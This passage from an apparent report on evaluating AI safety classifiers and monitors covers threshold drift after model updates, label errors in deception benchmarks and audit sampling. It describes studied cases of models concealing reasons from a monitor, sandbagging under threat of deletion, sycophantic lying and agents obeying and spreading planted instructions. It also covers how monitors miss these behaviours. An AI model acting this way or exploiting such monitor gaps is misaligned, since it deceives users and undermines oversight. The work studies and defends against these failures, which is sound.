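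Pooling can also make a useless classifier look good. Suppose 2% of exchanges are harmful in one month and 20% in the next, and a classifier scores every exchange with that month's harm rate. All scores within a month are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 in each month. If an analyst pools 1,000 exchanges from each month, the AUROC rises to 0.73, because most harmful exchanges come from the month with the higher score. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn weather forecasters about this effect, in which many common measures can misstate skill when an event is more frequent in some of the pooled samples than in others.

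A safety classifier's performance can change after its evaluation. The developer may update the model that the classifier guards or takes its input from. Users may send new kinds of requests, which can change the false-positive rate, recall or both. Unlike the weather, which doesn't respond to forecasts, people who want harmful help may also learn what the filter blocks and change how they ask, which lowers the scores of harmful cases and so reduces recall.

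### Frozen probes on updated models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens to a probe when a developer replaces the underlying model. Their probes use logistic regression on a model's activations to detect harmful prompts. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, set its threshold to flag at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. They ran 18 tests covering 16 updates between publicly released models, with two of the updates tested on two datasets each.

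Shire and Kim say a probe *fails closed* if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and *fails open* if the rate falls by half or more. Probes failed closed in ten of the 18 tests and failed open in one. The table shows six of these tests. A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruct model is trained further to follow instructions.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
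|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both instruct | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
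| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, both instruct | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

(The multipliers are averages over many random splits of the harmless prompts.)

The first row has the largest rise in average false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other test had a larger change. Recall doubled, so an operator who tracked only recall would have thought the probe had improved. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would have dropped from 3.8% to 0.5%.

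In the last row, the probe lost half its recall, but the AUROC again barely changed. An operator watching only the AUROC could not have noticed this failure or the opposite one in the first row.

These results show that a frozen threshold can fail unnoticed, but not how often it would fail in a commercial product. Eight of the ten tests that failed closed were in the first group of nine tests. Most of the updates in that group replaced a base model with an instruct model, and Shire and Kim gave both models plain text without the chat formatting that instruct models are trained with. In the second group, which used that formatting for instruct models, six of nine tests stayed within the limits. In two of the other three, the prompt formatting changed along with the model.

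How a probe fails can also depend on how it reads activations. In the second group, Shire and Kim averaged activations over the user's message. When they instead used only the last position, and so chose the layer again, the probe in the fourth row failed open rather than closed. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters.

### Why the AUROC hardly moves

An update that adds the same amount to every score keeps the scores in the same order, so the ROC curve and AUROC don't change, but the false-positive rate and recall at a fixed threshold can. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and those of harmful prompts with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 37%. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the AUROC is still 0.92, but the same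 threshold gives a false-positive rate of 15% and a recall of 83%.

Strict thresholds are especially sensitive because they lie in the thin tail of the scores for harmless inputs. With a threshold that allows 5% false positives, the same shift would raise the rate to about 37%, a sevenfold increase instead of a fifteenfold one. When Shire and Kim set their thresholds for 5% false positives, the number of tests that failed closed or open fell from eleven to six.

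Real updates can also spread the scores out or squeeze them together. Shire and Kim modelled both effects by replacing each old score s of a harmless prompt with

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁ / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities after it. In the second group of tests, they compared this formula with 63 combinations of update and layer. It matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, while a shift alone did so in 73.0%. On the 22 combinations where the rate had moved by more than that factor, the figures were 77% and 41%. The formula uses scores from the updated model, so it explains the change after the fact and doesn't forecast it.

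### Re-setting the threshold

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold can run them through the updated model and choose a new threshold that 1% of them reach. This takes one pass over about 1,000 prompts and no new labels. In the nine tests of the first group, it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

The same prompts can show whether a repair is needed. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim counted how many stored prompts reached the old threshold before and after the update. Comparing the two counts flagged 93.6% of the combinations in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and left 88.6% of the rest unflagged. A rule based on falls in AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the combinations in which the rate had doubled or halved.

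Re-setting the threshold does not always restore recall. After the Mistral update in the first row, recall fell from 39.6% to 35.1% even at the new threshold, and on the second dataset it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven tests of the group, recall stayed close to its old value or rose.

A new threshold does not change the classifier's scores. An operator who reads those scores as probabilities also has to recalibrate them, which usually requires both harmful and harmless labelled cases.

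The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. After the Phi-3 update, the overall false-positive rate was only 1.2 times its old value, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest. An operator whose users often write such prompts would see far more false alarms than they would expect from the overall rate.

### Updates that damage the ranking

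Shire and Kim's AUROCs were unusually stable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two instruct models after twelve kinds of update and found that some often damage the probes' ranking of inputs too. *Quantization*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases.

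The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table combines all the updates.

| Probe detects | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes prompts | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that resemble them | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

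A developer who tracked AUROC would repair the personal-information probe first, but the high-stakes probe lost the most recall at a 1% false-positive rate. However, Duan tested the high-stakes probe on artificial prompts built from templates.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model with LoRA, and the median fall in AUROC was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA tests. They can't explain the gap, because the two studies differed in models, data, tasks and amount of training. Evaluators therefore need to measure after each update whether the ranking still holds.

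The information that the probes need usually survives a model update. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 damaged cases, with a repair defined as recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing AUROC back above 0.70.

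That standard does not cover the threshold. Shire and Kim tried the same kind of repair with two ways of fitting the mapping. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests of the first group with one method, and in six of the nine with the other, which allows only rotations and reflections. An operator who repairs the ranking this way still has to check the threshold separately.

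### Confident scores after the ranking has failed

A classifier can stay fairly confident even after an update destroys its ranking. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression to detect toxic comments from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. They then disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update. The AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the wrong verdicts, 72% had a confidence above 0.8. ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the largest disturbance.

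The classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Random noise in those numbers shifts the sum by a random amount, which can turn it from strongly positive to strongly negative. The verdict is then wrong, but the classifier's confidence is still high because the sum is far from zero. An operator who watched only average confidence could easily miss the failure and would need labelled cases to find it.

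Sahoo and colleagues simulated model updates by disturbing the embeddings, and the disturbances may have been much larger than those from a real update. They describe the point of failure as a rotation of the embedding by about one degree, but their formula for random noise gives roughly 30 degrees. It adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, which makes the disturbance about 0.6 times as long as the embedding. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and none of Shire and Kim's 18 tests showed a collapse nearly as severe. The simulation is better evidence that confidence is a poor warning sign than that updates usually make a classifier fail.

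### Good ranking with a useless threshold

A threshold can be wrong even without an update. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) built monitors that read an agent's activations to catch a hijacking before the agent acts. One monitor used a weighted sum of four signals, with fixed weights. On 200 recorded tasks, 160 of which contained an attack, its AUROC was 0.999. Its accuracy was 98% at a threshold of 0.453 but only 20% at 0.5, the same as flagging nothing. The sum was not a probability, so 0.5 had no special meaning. In a separate test on artificial cases, even well-chosen thresholds drifted when the monitors moved to a new domain, although the monitors still ranked the cases perfectly.

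A model update can also change the outcomes while the classifier's scores stay the same. Sinha trained a probe to separate 141 runs in which an agent obeyed a planted instruction from 139 other runs. The probe flagged all 141 before the agent acted. It also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent saw an instruction and ignored it, and 18 of the 40 runs without an attack. It had learned to recognize attacks rather than obedience, and 55% of its flags were correct. If the developer then made the agent resistant enough to obey only 24 of the 240 attacks, and the probe flagged the same runs as before, its precision would fall to 9%.

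Sinha then trained monitors only on attacked runs, to tell whether the agent obeyed or resisted the attack, and tested them on new inputs. The *centroid* probe compares a run's activations with the average of each group. The text classifier weighs the words the agent has seen.

| Monitor | AUROC on familiar attacks | AUROC on new attack wordings | AUROC on travel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid probe | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.837 |
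| Logistic regression probe | 0.853 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Text classifier | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.717 |

The logistic regression probe clearly beat the centroid probe on familiar attacks but did worse than it on both kinds of new input. The new sets contain only 33 and 15 runs in which the agent obeyed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the result is consistent with other work in which agent detectors failed on a second benchmark and lie detectors failed on new kinds of lie. When Sinha pooled the two new sets, the centroid probe's AUROC was 0.724, lower than on either set alone, because its scores were on a different scale in each set.

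### What each position needs to re-measure

The AUROC did not reveal the failure of the frozen thresholds, although it held up through most of Shire and Kim's updates and exposed the collapse in the simulation. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a fair summary only if the operator re-sets the threshold after each update.

If errors are weighted by how bad they are, failing closed can be an improvement. Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 harmful ones. After the Mistral update in the first row, the frozen threshold catches 395 more harmful prompts and flags about 141,000 more harmless ones. That is an accidental improvement for an operator who considers a miss more than about 357 times as bad as a false alarm. The update in the last row lets 373 more harmful prompts through and avoids about 9,400 false alarms, which is a loss for anyone who considers a miss more than about 25 times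 as bad as a false alarm. To tell whether an update helped, operators need to remeasure both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

A full joint distribution also goes out of date, and measuring it once protects an operator no better than measuring the AUROC once. It is more useful than the AUROC when the operator measures again, because they can see which part of the distribution has changed and choose a fix accordingly.

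| What has moved | Cases needed to detect it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmless cases, p(f \| x = 0) | Stored harmless prompts and a sample of recent harmless traffic | Re-set the threshold |
| Scores of harmful cases, p(f \| x = 1) | Labelled harmful cases, including recent ones | Retrain the classifier, or realign it after an update |
| Base rate, p(x) | A labelled sample of all traffic | Correct the probabilities and reconsider the threshold |

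The operator can also track p(f), the distribution of scores on live traffic, every day without labels. A rise in high scores could mean more harmful requests or more false alarms. Rescoring stored prompts helps to separate the two, because their scores will have risen if a model update changed the classifier but not if the traffic changed instead.

Stored harmful prompts become outdated as people learn to get around a filter, a problem that mostly doesn't affect stored harmless prompts. The filter's recall may stay high on last year's attacks while falling on current ones, so an operator has to keep adding recent cases.

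How often to repeat these tests depends on what has changed. Duan recommends re-testing probes after every fine-tuning but only spot-checking them after quantization. Sahoo and colleagues would go further and retrain the classifier with every model update. Operators get no notice when requests change or users adapt, so they have to check for those changes on a regular schedule. If they record the date and model version with each score and outcome, analysts can compare periods instead of pooling them.

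## Whether the true outcome can be known

Every measure described so far compares scores with outcomes, and the example of 1,000 exchanges took the outcomes as given. Evaluators of real classifiers usually have only a *label*, written y, which is a person's or another AI model's verdict on whether a case was harmful. Some can do better, as Storf and colleagues did by using a program to confirm sabotage. But no program can confirm that a question about viruses came from a would-be attacker, or that a model meant to mislead.

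An evaluator with labels estimates the joint distribution of scores and labels, p(f, y). It depends on the true distribution and on the labeller's mistakes:

p(f, y) = p(y | f, x = 0) · p(f, x = 0) + p(y | f, x = 1) · p(f, x = 1)

Mistakes in the recorded outcomes distort the measures in a predictable way if they are equally common at every score, but they can make a useless classifier look perfect if their frequency varies with the score.

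### Mistakes unrelated to the score

Suppose a reviewer labels the 1,000 exchanges and gets a random 5% wrong. The reviewer correctly labels 76 of the 80 harmful exchanges as harmful, but also labels 46 of the 920 harmless ones as harmful. More than a third of the 122 exchanges labeled harmful are therefore harmless.

| Measure | With true outcomes | With 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.755 |
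| Recall at a threshold of 0.9 | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| False-positive rate at 0.9 | 0.87% | 1.1% |
| Precision at 0.9 | 84% | 80.6% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| Brier score | 0.0461 | 0.0836 |

Most of the measures get worse, but calibration appears to improve. The wrong labels raise the apparent harm rate in the lowest group from 1% to 5.9%, which happens to be close to that group's score of 0.05.

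An equation in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) implies a simple rule for the AUROC. Write u for the share of cases labelled harmful that really are harmful, and v for the share of cases labelled harmless that are really harmful. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (u − v) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here u is 76/122 and v is 4/878, so the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.618 × 0.413 = 0.755. The factor u − v is the same for every classifier tested on the same labels. Random mistakes therefore move every AUROC towards 0.5 without changing how the classifiers rank, except by chance. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) reports a similar result for a broad class of mistakes that depend on the case.

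Recall at a strict false-positive rate is more sensitive to label errors than AUROC is. Suppose a perfect detector scores every harmful case above every harmless one, but 2% of the cases labelled harmless are really harmful and all other labels are correct. The mislabelled cases have the highest scores in the group labelled harmless. At a measured false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold therefore lies in the middle of the harmful scores, and measured recall is 50%. Measured AUROC is still 0.99.

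Poor labels are therefore a problem for all three positions, and replacing the joint distribution with one number doesn't avoid it. If the labeller's error rates are known, an evaluator who publishes the full table can correct it row by row. For the top row, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.806 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 84%, the true harm rate.

### Labelling deception

Deception detectors have the hardest labelling problem because the outcome depends on what a model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of *strategic deception* they can confidently label. The paper defines strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something.

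Some false signals involve no attempt to deceive. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has led to playtime before. A poker player who bluffs acts because of what the opponent will believe. To tell a habit from a plan, an observer can change what the audience believes and see whether the behavior changes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly skeptical, it has probably learned a habit.

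The same doubt arises with AI models. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, developers rewarded a model for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to conceal its reason, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. We can't tell which from its summaries alone.

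Role-play also makes labels uncertain. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and voice. MASK's procedure would label this dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that the question may have drawn Gemini's attention to how artificial the prompts were.

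A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity. When they instead told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the identity when asked to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. An evaluator who compared Gemini's answer under that instruction with its answer under neutral instructions would label an honest mistake as a lie.

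Labels can be wrong even when the model's belief is clear. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asked whether a church's staff knew of any rodents there. The model admitted that they did, then invented reassuring details about where the animals were. MASK labeled the reply "honest" because it checks only whether the reply contradicts one chosen statement, in this case that the staff know about the rodents. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between MASK's labels and the verdicts of a language model that read the whole transcript. They add that such errors matter less for MASK's original purpose, which is to compare how often different models lie.

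Cooney and colleagues found a more basic fault in part of Liars' Bench, another set of tests for lie detectors. In that part, a model counts as lying if it wrongly answers a dangerous question that it can answer correctly in a harmless setting. They had another model check the answers marked as correct, and it disagreed with 34% of them in the samples labelled as lies and 13% in those labelled honest. The checking model may have made mistakes, but some of the supposed lies could be correct answers.

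### Ways around the problem

Researchers can avoid judging intent by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, as Cooney and colleagues do. Such falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, and for many plain facts a researcher can test what the model believes by asking the question in many neutral ways. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising, but point out that habit, role-play and changed beliefs can still make the labels wrong.

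The definition also labels some harmless statements as lies. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, gives an example from Liars' Bench. A model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie even though the model has told the reader the truth. Conversely, the definition can miss a misleading report, because an agent may leave out a failure without saying anything false.

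With natural examples, researchers don't have to train or instruct a model to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often make false claims about the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. The researchers selected 90 questions generated by GPT-5.2 for the test, with more than 1,500 reference facts. When asked to classify its own answers as true or false, a censored model did almost as well as an uncensored one. This is encouraging, but the reference facts came from another language model, and an occasional correct answer doesn't prove that the false ones were deliberate.

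A model's written reasoning is clearer evidence if it includes a plan to deceive, which leaves little doubt. But a labeller who relies on written reasoning will mark deception as honest when the model doesn't write out its plan. Detectors that only recognize talk of deception will then look better than they are.

Cooney and colleagues ran into this bias. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only training examples whose reasoning showed the belief. They then checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as whether a model used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. A language model that read the reasoning detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of recall and the share of honest answers it passed). Detectors that used activations or word probabilities scored only 0.50 to 0.65. The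 researchers acknowledge that part of that gap comes from the choice of examples. They also note that a researcher must already have some way to detect a lie to prove that a model is lying, so the tests favor detectable lies.

An agent's actions can contradict what it says, which provides another source of evidence. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases, although the reasons for an agent's behavior are often hard to determine. Zhang and colleagues ignored intent, and that approach is enough for a user who only wants to know whether to trust the agent's report.

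Smith and colleagues also suggest testing detectors in games, which need no labels for individual statements. Two equally able players compete at a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. But it may have learned to recognise features of the game rather than lies. In Werewolf, for example, players with a secret role have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by guessing roles.

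### The August 2026 lie-detector study

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much labels can affect a large study. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In one setting, a model had to choose a chess move after reading that it would be deleted if it played too well. In another, a model learned from examples that a star marked the right answer, then chose a wrong starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Other settings tested whether models would agree with a user's mistake or defend a false claim in character.

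To label lies, they asked the model each question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed these candidates with full information about the correct answers and removed borderline cases. About 25% of the labels changed.

The changes were concentrated in cases of *sycophancy*, where a model changes its answer to please the user, and *self-sycophancy*, where it favors text presented as its own. A user's hint sometimes changed an answer at random, and the original method counted the change as a lie whenever it moved toward the answer the user had hinted at. For self-sycophancy, 46% of the labels were unstable when GPT-5 reviewed them.

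The reviewed labels may be better, but they are far from certain. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with one human annotator's on five to ten examples in each of seven categories. Agreement ranged from 60% to 100% across categories and covered 53 of the 65 examples overall. The comparison didn't include self-sycophancy, the category with the least stable labels. The researchers write that they "find it difficult to trust even our best labels".

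They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies in transcripts, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the original model. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked well on another kind, but detectors trained on other lies could hardly detect deliberate underperformance. More variety in the training data did not help.

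Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The model may have no access to the cause of its answer, so it can't report that a star influenced it. Some of the labelled lies may be habitual rather than planned. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case the label is wrong. In each case, a detector could do well on familiar types by learning to recognise the setting instead of what lies have in common.

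Random labelling mistakes alone can't easily explain the gap between the results on familiar and new types. If a quarter of the final labels were still wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.75 on a balanced test. That matches the best result on new types. But the same rate of mistakes would have limited the result on familiar types to 0.75, and the detectors reached 0.95. Either the labels for the new types were much worse, or the detectors had learned patterns specific to the familiar ones. Those patterns could include predictable labelling mistakes. If the labels treat agreement with the user as lying, for instance, a detector can score well by flagging agreement.

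Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-235B did much better, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when researchers asked it about the lies. This suggests large models can recognize many of these cases. However, another language model had reviewed the labels, so some of Qwen's agreement with them could come from the two models making the same mistakes.

### A detector that tracks the label

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, examined DonkeyRail, a classifier meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. It scores a reply by how closely its wording resembles the records the agent has read. In its stored test set of 2,995 replies, a reply counted as infected if it contained a fixed role-playing phrase, and the AUROC was 0.998. The labels had a known link to the scores, because copying text tends to raise a reply's score and also makes the reply more likely to be labelled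 infected.

Xiao measured the spread of instructions directly. An email agent read a planted record containing an instruction to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. Its reply went to a second agent and then a third, each with a new ticket number. A reply counted as harmful only if both later agents added seven to their new numbers, so copying an old answer wasn't enough. With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, 19 of 72 versions of the instruction spread.

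At its default threshold, the classifier caught 11 of the 19. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including all 30 in which Luna had correctly quoted or reused a text at the user's request. Across this experiment and an earlier one combined, the classifier's AUROC for distinguishing replies that spread the instruction was 0.76 against attacked replies that did not spread it and 0.53 against legitimate replies. None of the replies contained the old role-playing phrase, so the original rule would have labelled all of them harmless.

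The labels explain only part of the fall from 0.998 to 0.53, because the replies were also different. Half of Xiao's legitimate tasks involved copying, probably a far larger share than in ordinary email. But Xiao proves that a perfect AUROC against a label guarantees nothing about the AUROC against the true outcome.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labeller calls every case above 0.5 harmful and the rest harmless. The AUROC against the labels is 1. Suppose also that each label has a 60% chance of being right, whatever the score. A truly harmful case then has a 60% chance of scoring above 0.5, and a truly harmless one has a 40% chance. If we pair harmful cases with harmless ones at random, the harmful case is in the upper half and the harmless one in the lower half in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. Both are in the same half in 48% of pairs, and the harmful case scores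 higher in half of those. The true AUROC is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, and it would be 0 if the labels were always wrong.

Publishing the whole joint distribution of scores and labels would not reveal this failure, because the table would also look perfect. The evaluator needs a sample of cases with both the label and an independent measure of harm.

Sometimes the true outcome depends on facts outside the text. Xiao built 64 pairs of identical transcripts in which an agent shared contact details. A company policy outside the transcript allowed sharing in one case of each pair and prohibited it in the other. A classifier that saw only the text could get at most 64 of the 128 right, while one that checked the policy got all 128 right.

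### When reviewers see only flagged cases

A deployed classifier also affects which outcomes its operator learns about, because reviewers usually open only the cases it flags. Suppose they do this with the 1,000 exchanges in the example and correctly label every case they open.

| Threshold | Exchanges reviewed | Harmful exchanges found | Precision | Misses found | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
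| 0.9 | 50 | 42 | 84% | 0 | 52.5% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 72 | 36% | 0 | 90% |

The precision figures are right, but the reviewers find no misses at either threshold. An operator who judged by these reviews would prefer the higher threshold, which lets through 38 harmful exchanges instead of eight. The AUROC calculated from the 200 exchanges reviewed at the lower threshold is also too low, at 0.760 instead of 0.913, because the many harmless exchanges with low scores are missing. The harm rates at scores of 0.4 and 0.9 are still correct, so the reviews measure part of the joint distribution.

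A random audit of unflagged cases can estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed. At a threshold of 0.9, 950 exchanges go unflagged. If reviewers open a random 200 of them, they should find about eight harmful ones. Each represents 950 / 200 = 4.75 unflagged exchanges, which gives an estimate of 38 misses. Since 42 harmful exchanges were flagged, estimated recall is 42/80, or 52.5%. An audit this small is sensitive to chance, and finding four harmful exchanges would put the estimate at 69%, while finding 12 would put it at 42%.

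The operator can get a more accurate estimate by drawing more of the audited cases from the higher scores, as Pinterest does when it estimates how common violations are. Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 150 exchanges scored 0.4 and 100 of the 800 scored 0.05. They should find about 20 harmful exchanges in the first group, which count 1.5 times each, and one in the second, which counts eight times. This again gives an estimate of 38 misses, but the typical error falls from about 12 to about 8 for the same amount of work.

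Auditors should not see the scores, because a low score could lead them to think a case is harmless. Their mistakes would then depend on the score, as in Xiao's example. Companies that promise not to read their customers' inputs can't run such audits.

### What a blocked request would have led to

Auditors can't observe outcomes that the classifier prevented. A reviewer can read a blocked request and judge whether it broke the rules, but not whether the person would have gone on to hurt anyone. If 42 of 50 blocked requests asked for prohibited help but only one of the 50 would have led to harm, precision is 84% measured against the rules and 2% measured against harm.

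This gap matters most to people who judge classifiers by how much harm their decisions do. Suppose an attack would do 10,000 units of harm, and blocking a request does 3. If one prohibited request in 100 would lead to an attack, allowing a request does 100 units of harm on average, so blocking is better. If the rate is one in 10,000, allowing a request does 1 unit of harm on average, so allowing it is better. A company that blocks all such requests will not learn from them which rate is right. It may not learn by allowing them either, because any harm would happen elsewhere and perhaps much later.

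Developers can often let an agent's action run where it does no damage. Xiao let every chain of agents finish before checking which replies the classifier would have flagged. A company could also replay blocked commands on a copy of the user's system, or have a new monitor only record flags for a time before letting it block anything. Recording flags without blocking shows what happens after a flag, but it leaves users unprotected unless another safeguard is in place.

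Evaluators can't copy a person who asks for dangerous help and test what the copy would do with it. An operator could let through a small random share of the requests it would otherwise block and follow what happens, which may be reasonable for spam but not for biological weapons. When a weaker model answers instead, as with Claude Fable 5, the conversation can continue, and the user's next questions may give some evidence of what they wanted. Evaluators would have to label that evidence, and it would still show intent, not the outcome.

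## Whether there is enough data to estimate the distribution

A published table of scores and outcomes gives counts from a sample, which evaluators use to estimate the true share of cases with each combination of score and outcome. The more detailed the table, the fewer cases there are for estimating each share. This is the oldest objection to using the joint distribution, and it is most serious where harm is rare.

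### How many numbers a comparison takes

Suppose two forecasters predict the same events. One uses I distinct forecasts, the other uses J, and there are K possible outcomes. The joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes gives the share of events in each of the I × J × K combinations. The shares add up to 1, so only IJK − 1 of them need to be estimated. Brooks and Doswell give the example of cloud cover in tenths, which takes 11 values. Comparing two forecasters then requires estimating 11 × 11 × 11 − 1 = 1,330 numbers.

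Safety classifiers are easier to compare because the outcome has only two values. Comparing two classifiers with ten score levels each requires estimating 10 × 10 × 2 − 1 = 199 probabilities. One classifier alone requires 10 × 2 − 1 = 19, and a yes-or-no monitor requires three, which can be its recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate. Finer scales raise the number quickly, so a single monitor that scores in whole numbers from 0 to 100 requires 201.

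An evaluator who makes a separate table for each of the two ten-level classifiers needs to estimate only 37 numbers, because the tables share a base rate. But separate tables don't show whether the classifiers miss the same harmful cases, which an operator would want to know before running both.

Brooks and Doswell had a much larger problem because the daily temperature changes in their data covered 73 whole degrees. Comparing two forecasters in full would have taken 73³ − 1 = 389,016 numbers, and the data covered only 590 days. They sorted the changes into 11 bins and judged each forecaster separately, which cut the count to 11² − 1 = 120. Even so, 76 of the 121 cells in the human forecasters' table were empty. Most of those cells stand for large mistakes that the forecasters never made in that period. The table shows that such mistakes are uncommon but doesn't show how often they occur.

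### What rarity does to a test

Nine of the 19 numbers for a ten-level classifier describe how it scores harmful cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, evaluators have to label about 100,000 cases from ordinary traffic to find 100 harmful ones, an average of ten for each score level. They can collect harmful cases separately, as most benchmarks do, but then they have to assume that those cases resemble the harmful cases in real traffic.

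Suppose a classifier catches all 100 harmful cases. If its true miss rate is u, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − u)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when u is 2.95%, so a miss rate of almost 3% is still plausible. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. If an event never occurs in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect.

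The limit also applies when developers choose a threshold to avoid misses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful record, and evaluates its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. The paper claims zero misses only for the observed data. If a threshold is set this way from 100 independent harmful records, up to about 3% of new harmful records could still score below it.

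Harmless cases are easier to find, but estimating a low false-positive rate takes many of them. Ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases give a rate of 1%, with a 95% range from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that range, the precision of a classifier with 50% recall at a base rate of 0.1% could be from 3% to 9%.

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports such ranges for a detector of malicious instructions planted in documents that a model looks up. The detector caught 99.4% of 311 malicious records (range 97.7% to 99.8%) and wrongly flagged 2.6% of 342 safe ones (range 1.4% to 4.9%). The test set also had six records labelled "suspicious", and the detector labelled only one of them correctly, so the range for its recall on that class is much wider, from 3% to 56%.

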